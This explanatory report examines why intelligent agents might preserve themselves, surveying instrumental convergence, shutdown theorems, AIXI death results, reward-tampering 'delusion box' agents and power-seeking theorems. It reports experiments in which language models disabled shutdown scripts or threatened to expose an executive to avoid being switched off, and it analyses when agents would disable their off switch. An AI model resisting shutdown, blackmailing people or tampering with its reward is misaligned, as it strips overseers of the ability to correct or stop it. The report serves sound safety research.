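# Where self-preservation in intelligent agents comes from

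## The question and the terms it needs

Self-preserving behaviour is behaviour that makes an agent's continued operation more likely, whatever produces it. Animals show it when they eat, hide or run from a predator, and a robot vacuum cleaner shows it when it drives back to its charger. In shutdown tests that Chin (2026) reviews in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, some language models (AI systems that learn to write by training on huge quantities of text) rewrote or disabled the script that was about to switch them off. Researchers disagree about where this behaviour comes from. Some expect it from any sufficiently intelligent agent with a task. Others think that natural selection, predators or training has to produce it.

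Both sides use chess as an example. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016) reasons that a machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. He thinks the same logic covers almost any simple goal, whether or not the system evolved, so nobody would need to build in a fear of death.

On the other side, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them, and that AI systems, which have no such history, never needed to evolve them. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* uses the chess example to argue for the same side, since no chess engine resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver mate.

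The two chess claims are compatible. Omohundro's is about what a player with a lasting goal would have reason to do. An ordinary chess engine compares board positions, which don't include whether the engine is plugged in. So part of the dispute is about which machines have goals that give them a reason to avoid being unplugged.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook and has long defended the argument from goals, now adds another possible source. He says that systems trained to imitate people also pick up the human wish to stay alive, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*.

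### Agents, goals and intelligence

In this report, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts based on that information. A rabbit, a vacuum cleaner with sensors, and a language model that can open files and send e-mail are all agents. An agent may or may not be conscious.

A goal is an outcome that an agent selects its actions to bring about. The sea is not a goal of water running downhill, because the water does not select its route. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. Future of Life Institute's *Could We Switch Off a Dangerous AI?* gives the example of a distance runner whose final goal (the institute calls it "terminal") may be to finish a marathon. Buying new trainers and building up stamina are then instrumental goals.

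An agent can have an instrumental goal without any urge to pursue it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) objects to Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. Most people file a tax return because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want, but nobody would say they have a tax-filing drive. A machine that avoids shutdown for similar reasons may have nothing in it that resembles fear.

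"Intelligence" in this literature mostly means skill at finding means to ends. Bostrom defines it as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Russell gives nearly the same description of what AI researchers were trying to build from the late 1950s until about 2020, which was the ability to choose actions likely to succeed in serving one's own interests. Zador and LeCun also hold that intelligence helps an agent achieve a goal but never supplies the goal. Both sides therefore accept that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent want anything in particular. They disagree about whether an intelligent agent with a goal other than survival will find survival useful for achieving it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same instrumental goals, including survival, would help agents with many different final goals.

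### Three senses of self-preservation

"The agent preserves itself" can be a claim only about behaviour. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low and resumes cleaning after it has charged. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall uses this example in an article that the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reports in *Защо някои ИИ отказват да бъдат спрени* ("Why some AIs refuse to be stopped"). The designers built in this response, so we don't need to suppose that the machine wants to keep going.

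The same sentence can also mean that the agent wants to survive as a means to something else. For example, a father sells his motorbike because his family lives on his wages, then buys another when his youngest child leaves home. He avoided the risk so that he could support his family, and accepted it again once they no longer depended on him.

It can also mean that the agent wants survival for its own sake. A very old woman whose affairs are in order and who has no unfinished projects might still want to live another year. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motivation often seem to place some final value on their own survival. An artificial agent need not, he adds, but it could still care about survival instrumentally under a fairly wide range of conditions.

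Much of the public argument mixes these senses. In an online exchange after the Scientific American article, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces, Russell maintained that a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee would act against a person who might switch it off, even without a built-in survival instinct. LeCun replied that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. He meant this as an objection, but it describes wanting survival as a means, which is all Russell had claimed. LeCun's reply does imply that such a motive ends with the task, which matters a good deal if the task is short.

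Behaviour alone often doesn't show which sense applies. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it. Zador and LeCun call this an act of self-preservation. Marshall asks whether HAL was trying to stay alive or had gone too far in trying to complete its mission, and either motive would lead to the same killings.

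Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, puts the difference between the two motives into symbols. An agent that wants survival for itself chooses its actions so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}[alive_t]\right],$$

while an agent for which survival is only useful maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_t\right].$$

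Here $t$ counts time steps and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The term $\mathbb{1}[alive_t]$ equals 1 if the agent is still running at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $r_t$ is the reward at that step, which might come from cups of coffee or anything else. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as it would now.

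Altman argues that in most environments the two agents can behave identically, because an agent that is switched off can't collect coffee either. Few experiments include a situation in which the two would choose differently, such as a choice between a large reward that ends the agent's existence and a long existence with no reward.

### How an experiment produces behaviour

Two methods account for most of the machine experiments on this subject, and they leave different traces in the result.

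An evolutionary experiment starts with a population of controllers, which turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. Each controller is typically a small artificial neural network, specified by a list of numbers (the strengths of its connections). The experimenter fills the first generation with random lists, so most of the robots spin on the spot or drive into walls. Each controller runs a real or simulated robot for a fixed time, and a fitness function scores it, for example by adding up the distance the robot covers without touching anything. The computer copies the lists with the best scores into the next generation, changing a few numbers at random (mutation), and the trials begin again. After enough rounds, often dozens or hundreds, the population may contain controllers that score well in ways the experimenter didn't foresee.

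In the basic version, no controller learns anything during its trial, and none has access to its score. A robot drives well because earlier lists of numbers that produced good driving were copied. An animal that dies young leaves no offspring, but an experimenter can copy a controller whose robot "died" halfway through a trial if it had already scored well. How much dying reduces a controller's chance of being copied therefore depends on the rules of the trial.

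Reinforcement learning adjusts a single agent as it acts. At each step the agent observes, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The learning procedure changes the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and total reward tends to rise over many thousands of attempts. Altman's formulas describe an agent for which this process has worked perfectly, which real training doesn't achieve. High reward during training also doesn't show what the agent has come to pursue, because its policy may be tracking something that was merely correlated with reward in training.

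### Four questions for every experiment

An evolved robot that recharges, a simulated prey animal that hides and a language model that blocks its own shutdown all show self-preserving behaviour. How much each result says about the source of that behaviour depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Did the experimenter score survival itself?
2. Did death end the collection of score?
3. Did something hunt the agent?
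4. Is there evidence that the agent represents its own continuation?

If the fitness function or the reward function rewards staying alive, an agent that stays alive shows that the search method works. For example, if an agent gets one point for every step it is running, Altman's second sum becomes his first. The result can still show how agents survive, but it can't support the claim that survival-seeking arises without being rewarded. Less obviously, a penalty for being caught or a score that counts the seconds until capture also rewards survival. A designer can also penalize survival-seeking. The Human Progress essay proposes telling a system that any resistance to shutdown will set its reward to zero.

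Even when survival earns no points directly, it may help an agent earn more of them, so it matters whether death ends the scoring. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point per tile and its battery lasts for 100 tiles' worth of driving. In a trial long enough for 300 tiles, a controller that ignores the charger stops at 100 points. Another sweeps 80 tiles, uses the last 20 tiles' worth of charge to reach the dock, recharges instantly and repeats the cycle, finishing with 240. Evolution will fill the population with the second type, although the fitness function contains nothing about batteries. If the trial is only long enough for 100 tiles, the robot that ignores the charger wins by 100 to 80, and recharging dies out.

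So the length of the trial can determine whether self-preserving behaviour appears at all. The discount factor has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. An agent that earns one point per step loses only its future points by being off, and these are worth 9 points at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 1 point at $\gamma = 0.5$. If an experiment kept awarding points after death, this incentive would disappear, and any remaining caution would need another explanation.

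One version of the selection argument holds that animals fear death because predators were trying to eat them, so the role of predators needs a separate question. Predators are only one candidate even in nature. Bostrom's list of what an evolved alien might plausibly care about includes them alongside food, air, temperature, injury and disease. If self-preserving behaviour appears in an experiment without predators, they aren't necessary for it. Showing that predators caused the behaviour requires a comparison group that lived without them. A battery drains in much the same way every time, but a predator may change its tactics, particularly in co-evolution, where two populations evolve together and the success of each depends on the behaviour of the other. The two pressures would therefore probably produce different habits, and an agent that has learned to dodge a predator may still roll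 off the edge of a table.

Whether an agent represents its own continuation is the hardest of the four questions to answer, and without an answer nobody can infer from the agent's behaviour that it wants to continue. To represent its continuation, the agent would need an internal state that stands for its existing later and affects what it does. A rabbit running from a fox may have no such state. Marshall points out that natural selection is a historical process in which traits that help survival and reproduction become more common, and that the individual rabbit gets no instruction to stay alive. A rule such as "large shape approaching, run" would be enough to make it flee. An agent that prepares for a threat before it arrives, or protects itself from a danger unlike any it has met, would provide better evidence that it represents its own continuation.

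People can interpret the same language-model result very differently. In one much-discussed test, a model working as a company's e-mail agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it threatens to expose him. Russell takes tests of this kind as proof of a very strong self-preservation instinct. Chin sees the behaviour as a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit and says that no study has shown a drive comparable to an animal's. The Human Progress essay argues that the model was continuing a story in the obvious direction, from a prompt that practically called for blackmail.

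*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the experimental evidence, does not endorse any of these readings. It notes that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way to preserve the goal, and that the models sometimes reasoned about their value to the organisation instead of any interest of their own. It concludes that the evidence cannot yet separate instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario's design, which seems right. Chin reports a more telling comparison, in which models resisted shutdown more when researchers told them they would never run again. But a model that was only continuing a story about a doomed machine might respond in the same way.

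How easy the four questions are to answer depends on the system. The first three have plain answers for an evolved robot, because anyone can read its fitness function and the rules of the trial. The fourth is harder, because the controller may be a few dozen numbers and it is unclear what a representation of the future would look like in them. A commercial language model presents nearly the reverse problem. It will write fluently about its own shutdown, but its training combined an enormous body of human text with rewards that outsiders mostly cannot inspect, and survival may have been scored somewhere in that training.

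## Why a goal can give an agent a reason to survive

Russell describes a robot whose only goal is to bring a cup of coffee to the person who asked for it. If someone switches the robot off on its way to the kitchen, no coffee arrives. A robot that chooses its actions by how likely they are to get the coffee delivered therefore has a reason to stay out of reach of anyone trying to switch it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", before it states the argument mathematically.

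*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses a chess-playing robot to argue that a goal can give an agent a reason to survive. Omohundro's talk on the paper, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), adds that chess robots, like military robots, could do harm. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) takes the reasoning further. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies the robot's goal. Being unplugged has very low utility, so a robot that maximises expected utility will adopt the subgoal of preventing it. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently, because a utility function that counts only chess assigns no penalty to murder.

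Bostrom leaves out the chess. His agent has any final goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent is still around later, it can often do things that make the goal more likely to succeed, and this gives it an instrumental reason to be around later. For one agent with one given goal, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve the goal.
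2. There is still something the agent could do to advance the goal.
3. The goal would go worse with the agent off, because nobody else would do the work as well.
4. The agent can predict this.
5. It has some way to make shutdown less likely, at a smaller cost to the goal than the risk of shutdown.

If all five hold, the agent will act to avoid shutdown. Thornley notes that readers who dislike saying a machine "knows" or "wants" things can substitute "acts as if it knows" and "acts as if it wants".

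The argument fails if any one of its premises does not hold. The agent's reason to survive ends when its task is done. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that it ends sooner if the AI becomes certain that the goal requires its own destruction. For example, a mine-clearing robot whose only goal is a safe field might drive onto the last mine.

The agent may also be replaceable. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the more capable one can take over. Similarly, Bostrom argues that a software agent that can copy itself need not care much about preserving any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal keeps running.

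According to Thornley, we can be fairly confident that MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, doesn't know people could shut it down and couldn't stop them even if it did. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, such as fetching coffee and respecting people's wishes. Surviving can help the agent achieve one goal and still be a bad idea overall. A robot that cares only about coffee has no such conflict. Whether most goals would give an agent a reason to survive is also disputed.

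### How much survival is worth

The premise about cost raises the question of how strong the reason is. Suppose the robot earns a reward $r$ at every step while it is running. Discounted by $\gamma$ per step, the rewards of a robot that runs for ever add up to

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 10. We can represent death as a state that the robot can never leave and in which it receives a reward of 0 at every step.

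Now suppose that after each step there is a 5% chance that someone switches the robot off for good. A reward $k$ steps ahead then counts only if the robot survives $k$ of these chances, which has probability $0.95^k$. If $p$ is the risk per step, the expected total becomes

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 6.9.$$

Removing the risk is therefore worth about 3.1, or roughly three steps' pay. Other discount factors and rewards give very different answers:

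| Discount factor | Reward per step | Value with no risk | Value with a 5% risk per step | Gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 16.8 | 83.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −10 | −6.9 | −3.1 |

A robot that maximizes reward has reason to disable its off switch only if it gains more reward than it gives up by doing so. Suppose that disabling the switch takes several steps, during which the robot earns no reward and someone can still turn it off. At a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch is worthwhile if it takes two steps but not three. At 0.99, it is worthwhile even if it takes 29 steps. At 0.5, even one step is too many, so the robot would leave the switch alone even if it understood perfectly what the switch does.

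With a reward of −1 per step, the robot keeps losing reward until it is shut down. The 5% risk of shutdown therefore raises its expected total reward, and a certain shutdown would raise it more.

Subtracting 2 from each reward can reverse the robot's behaviour because it lowers the total reward for a long life more than for a short one, while the reward for being dead stays at 0. If every plan ran for the same number of steps, subtracting a constant would lower all the totals equally and change no decision. If the designer also lowered the reward in the death state to −2, the robot would avoid shutdown exactly as before. Its behaviour depends on whether the reward for living is higher or lower than the reward for being dead.

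Most tasks mix penalties and rewards. Suppose the coffee robot loses 1 per step on the way, gains 20 on delivery, and can then be off without penalty. At a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery five steps away is worth about 7.7, so the robot has a reason to survive until it hands over the cup. A delivery fifteen steps away is worth about −3.8, so the robot would do better to be off from the start.

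One way to make a machine that doesn't resist being switched off is to give it negative rewards while it runs. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an optimal agent that knows its environment and receives negative rewards everywhere except in the shutdown state, where it receives 0, so it heads for shutdown.

Giving an agent the goal of shutting down does not guarantee that it will shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that is supposed to shut down but has come to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. Such an agent may stay on to keep taking those steps.

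### Death for an ideal agent

AIXI is a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent reinforcement learner. No computer could run it, but it is useful for proving what an agent would do if it were not limited by its intelligence. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out how AIXI and a better-informed variant, AI-mu, would treat their own deaths.

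At each step, these agents act and then receive a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AI-mu knows the true probability of every percept from the start, while AIXI has to learn these probabilities. Roughly, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as percepts arrive.

Some programs run for ever without producing another output, and no general method can weed them all out in advance. For this reason AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die. In symbols, the probability of death after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is

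$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a),$$

where $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ is the probability that the environment $\nu$ gives to the percept $e$. If there are three possible percepts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the chance of death is 0.05. The interpretation is natural because these agents are only rules for choosing an action after each percept. If no percept comes, there are no more actions.

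Martin and colleagues then prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a permanent death state with reward 0. Nobody has to write that 0 into the agent. They conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. This makes it harder to find out, by looking inside a machine, whether it represents its own continuation.

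Whether AI-mu avoids certain death depends on the sign of its rewards. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and at least one available action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so AI-mu never chooses certain death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive has a value below 0, so AI-mu takes a fatal action whenever it has one. Shifting the usual reward range of 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. These two theorems cover only certain and immediate death. For smaller risks, the agent has to weigh probabilities, as in the coffee example.

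AIXI is less predictable, because it has to estimate how dangerous its environment is and can never observe its own death. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that each step carries a 5% risk of death or that there is no risk, and starts out treating them as equally likely. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous hypothesis by 0.95, so after 100 steps they are about 1 to 170. This happens even if the dangerous hypothesis is true, although in that case only about one agent in 170 survives that long.

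Martin and colleagues prove more generally that each time AIXI survives a real risk of dying, it shifts its belief from the true, risky environment towards an otherwise identical safe one. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero whatever the true chance is.

In the two-hypothesis example, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, removing the 5% risk is still worth about 3.1 to AI-mu. After surviving 100 steps by luck, AIXI values the same precaution at only about 0.02. An ideal learner can therefore have a sound reason to survive and still take fewer precautions over time, because it comes to underestimate the danger.

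AIXI doesn't lose all caution, though. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that stands near a cliff and can either take a perfectly safe action or jump off. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless, and it can go on believing that the fall would kill it.

### When the agent can write its own reward

In these examples the reward comes from outside. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what would happen if an agent could tamper with it. They compared four idealised agents modelled on AIXI:

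- The reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once, and it prefers to get there sooner.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

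Each agent has access to what Ring and Orseau call a delusion box, a device that runs a program of the agent's choosing on its observations before they reach it. The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it could otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself observations that show success, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

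So far the agents can't die. Ring and Orseau next put each agent's code inside the environment, where other things can alter it, and add a fifth agent for comparison. This survival agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original, and 0 otherwise.

A reinforcement-learning agent that uses a delusion box to get the maximum reward at every step can lose that reward only if its code changes. In the case that Ring and Orseau analyse, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" program that sets the box to output 0. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so its total reward equals the number of steps it survives. Optimal versions of this agent and the survival agent would behave identically because both are rewarded under the same condition, even though nobody gave the reinforcement-learning agent survival as a goal.

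The proof relies on quite special conditions. Its agents already know their environment, though Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to eventually behave the same way. The reinforcement-learning agent must also keep receiving true information about the world alongside its fake reward, or it couldn't detect threats. The result also depends on the simpleton earning 0. If this replacement program left the box reporting 1, the original agent would lose no reward by being overwritten and would have no reason to prevent it.

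The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have more difficulty staying safe while using the box. It has to replace their view of the world with invented observations, so they can't watch for danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning. But staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything, so it still has to investigate the world. In practice, its survival remains a means to learning, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent has nothing left to do but survive.

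### Agents that prevent shutdown and agents that cause it

Thornley's theorem applies to any agent whose preferences between outcomes satisfy certain conditions. The agent doesn't have to add up rewards, and its preferences don't have to be representable by a utility function.

In his set-up an agent has a shutdown button and three available actions. It can leave the button alone, in which case there is some probability that someone presses it, say 5%. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability, or try to cause it, which raises the probability. The choice affects only whether the button gets pressed, and has no effect on what happens afterwards in either case. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

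- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it predicts would follow.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to tamper with the button.
- If it is indifferent between certain prospects, it doesn't mind shifts of probability among them.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
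- It prefers A to B exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers someone to press it will reliably try to cause the pressing. In outline, the proof is that the agent doesn't mind tampering, so its three actions differ only in how likely they make each of the two outcomes, and it picks the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

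The theorem doesn't cover an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley argues that useful agents will seldom be in that position. He imagines an agent that discovers facts, and he pairs each of six short lives (in which it finds 0 to 5 facts) with each of six long ones. Suppose the agent prefers more facts to fewer within each length, and always either prefers one of two prospects or is indifferent between them. Then it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other pairs, at least 30, it prefers one life to the other, and tampering with the button could often help it get the life it prefers.

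When he discusses patience, he drops the assumption that the agent can tamper without giving anything up. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which seems a low standard for a useful agent. If someone is due to shut it down tonight, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent this and find tomorrow's 101 instead. If the agent discounts facts by a constant factor per day, any factor above about 0.5 gives it this preference. At 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts. Making an agent less patient reduces how much it will give up to survive, but also makes it worse at any job whose results come late.

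The 36-pair argument does not apply to an agent that has no preference between lives of different lengths. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards having no such preference. The agents collect coins in small grid worlds and can press a button that makes the game last longer. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary reinforcement learner presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained by Cullen's method chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and collects what it can in the time it has. It pursues its goal competently but has no reason to extend its life. However, it misses coins when it chooses the short game, and Thorstad notes that there is no limit to how many it can miss if the longer game offers enough of them.

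Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that an artificial agent might prefer to keep running only until someone asks it to shut down. His dog, similarly, would rather eat a disgusting thing it has found in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. The agent would learn from the request that continuing may lead to something terrible, and if it respects human wishes, it might also object to tampering with the shutdown button after such a request.

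This is a good reply for agents that care about what people want, but it is weak for the coffee robot. A request to shut down is evidence of what the person wants, but a robot that cares only about coffee has no reason to comply unless the request also suggests that the coffee will go better without the robot. Thorstad and Thornley disagree mostly about which goals real agents will have.

### What intelligence contributes

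Intelligence helps an agent predict how shutdown would affect its goal and find a way to avoid shutdown that is quick enough to be worthwhile. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. A less intelligent coffee robot will let anyone switch it off because it doesn't know what the switch does. A more intelligent one may understand the switch and also find a quicker way to disable it. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch is worthwhile if it takes two steps but not if it takes three.

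But the same intelligence would just as readily help a robot with negative rewards reach its off switch sooner. The goal determines whether the agent has anything left to do that requires staying alive, and the discount factor determines how much that remaining work counts now. The agent prefers to live if the reward for staying alive is higher than the reward it would get from death, and prefers to die if it is lower.

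Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find out how, which might happen before it became dangerously intelligent. No one would have to specify in advance what counts as too intelligent, or enforce a rule that the agent might get around. Martin and colleagues call the idea tentative and acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would itself be a hazard. They consider it a significant design problem to give the agent a relatively safe way to do so.

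## Whether the reason to survive holds for most goals

The coffee robot has a reason to stay on because of its particular goal. Bostrom makes the broader claim that survival would help agents with a wide range of final goals, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. If he is right, we can expect a machine to resist shutdown even if we don't know its goal.

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that this thesis combines the claim that something would be useful to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his projects, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Surviving often takes less effort than becoming a billionaire, since an agent that is already running only has to avoid being stopped. Still, an agent will give something up to survive only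 if its goal makes that worthwhile, and the dispute is about how many goals do.

### Counting goals

Suppose an agent can reach any of four end states. In one it is off, and in the other three it stays on permanently in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a random value for each end state, independently and from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so an agent that picks the best one stays on in three cases out of four.

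The count is the same without the random draw. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 6 of these, being off gets the 10. In the other 18, the agent stays on.

None of these agents values being on for its own sake. One stays on because what it wants most is in the kitchen, another because of something in the garden. If the only choice were between being off and being in the kitchen, half would choose each. More agents prefer staying on only because it gives them three options to choose from.

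### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for Markov decision processes, which are models with a list of states, a list of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would get it more reward.

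Shuffling which state gets which reward produces different versions of a reward function. A claim holds for "most reward functions" if, for every reward function, at least as many of all its possible versions favour the claim as go against it. The proof swaps rewards between states. If a version makes being off strictly best, exchanging the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Different starting versions give different results, so at least as many versions favour staying on as favour being off. In the four-state example, the same swap also works with the garden and the garage, so at least three versions favour staying on for every one that favours being off.

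Swapping works only if the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other. Where this symmetry holds exactly, the result covers every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to satisfy.

The shutdown result uses a looser condition and a more patient agent, one that maximises its average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such an agent ignores reward along the way and cares only about where it ends up. For most reward functions, it will not settle in any given state if it could settle in others. This applies to a spot in the middle of a room as well as to the off state, but a robot can cross the spot and move on. It can never leave the off state, so it has to avoid entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over"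 screen, while escaping leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

A less patient agent has less reason to stay on. Suppose that the agent in the four-state example can switch off now, or spend one step in a corridor and then choose between the kitchen, the garden and the garage. Let every reward be a random number between 0 and 1. The agent stays on if

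$$R_{off} < (1-\gamma)\,R_{corridor} + \gamma \max(R_{kitchen}, R_{garden}, R_{garage}).$$

The corridor's reward averages 1/2 and the best of the three others averages 3/4, so the chance of staying on is $1/2 + \gamma/4$. This is almost 75% at a discount factor of 0.99, 62.5% at 0.5, and exactly 50% at 0, where the agent considers only the next step.

The word "power" in the paper's title also has a technical meaning. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

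$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can get from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions. They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the fraction turns the total into a per-step average. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. A state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Surviving is "power-seeking" compared with dying in this sense only, and an agent that wants to save whales would seek this kind of power too.

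### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real agent is optimal in a complicated environment, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision procedure has settings that someone can change, such as its reward function. Suppose we can rearrange each setting that makes the procedure choose death in $n$ different ways that make it choose survival, and no two deadly settings lead to the same rearranged one. Then the settings that make it choose survival outnumber the deadly ones by at least $n$ to 1.

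A procedure that picks the best outcome is retargetable, and so is one that picks an outcome at random. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is also retargetable. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome is retargetable, because in the four-state example being off has the lowest value in only a quarter of cases. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable.

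This makes the theorem broader, but it also means that the theorem is only about behaviour that prolongs an agent's existence. An agent that picks at random among four end states, one of which is being shut off, will stay on three times out of four without wanting anything. We can use the theorem to judge whether survival is useful to an agent only if the agent chooses outcomes by how well they serve its goal.

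Ability matters because a training method can't direct an agent towards outcomes the agent never finds. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which rewards are rare. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, however the game's items are rewarded. A method that explores more widely can be made to leave the room by rewarding a sword in a later room more than a key in the first. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that stay alive and keep their options open under most reward settings.

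Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) relax a different assumption by considering an agent whose goal fits its training. As Thorstad describes their model, the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces optimal behaviour in the states it visited during training. It then reaches an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. Its training doesn't limit the rewards it may attach to these outcomes, so we can again swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. After the swap, a patient enough agent will no longer choose shutdown. Shutdown becomes less likely as the number of such states grows.

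### How to divide up the outcomes

This counting treats being off as a single state. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) proposes replacing that state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. Suppose our agent can choose among nine dreams instead of one off state. It now has twelve end states, nine of them in Dreamland, and it ends up there in three cases out of four.

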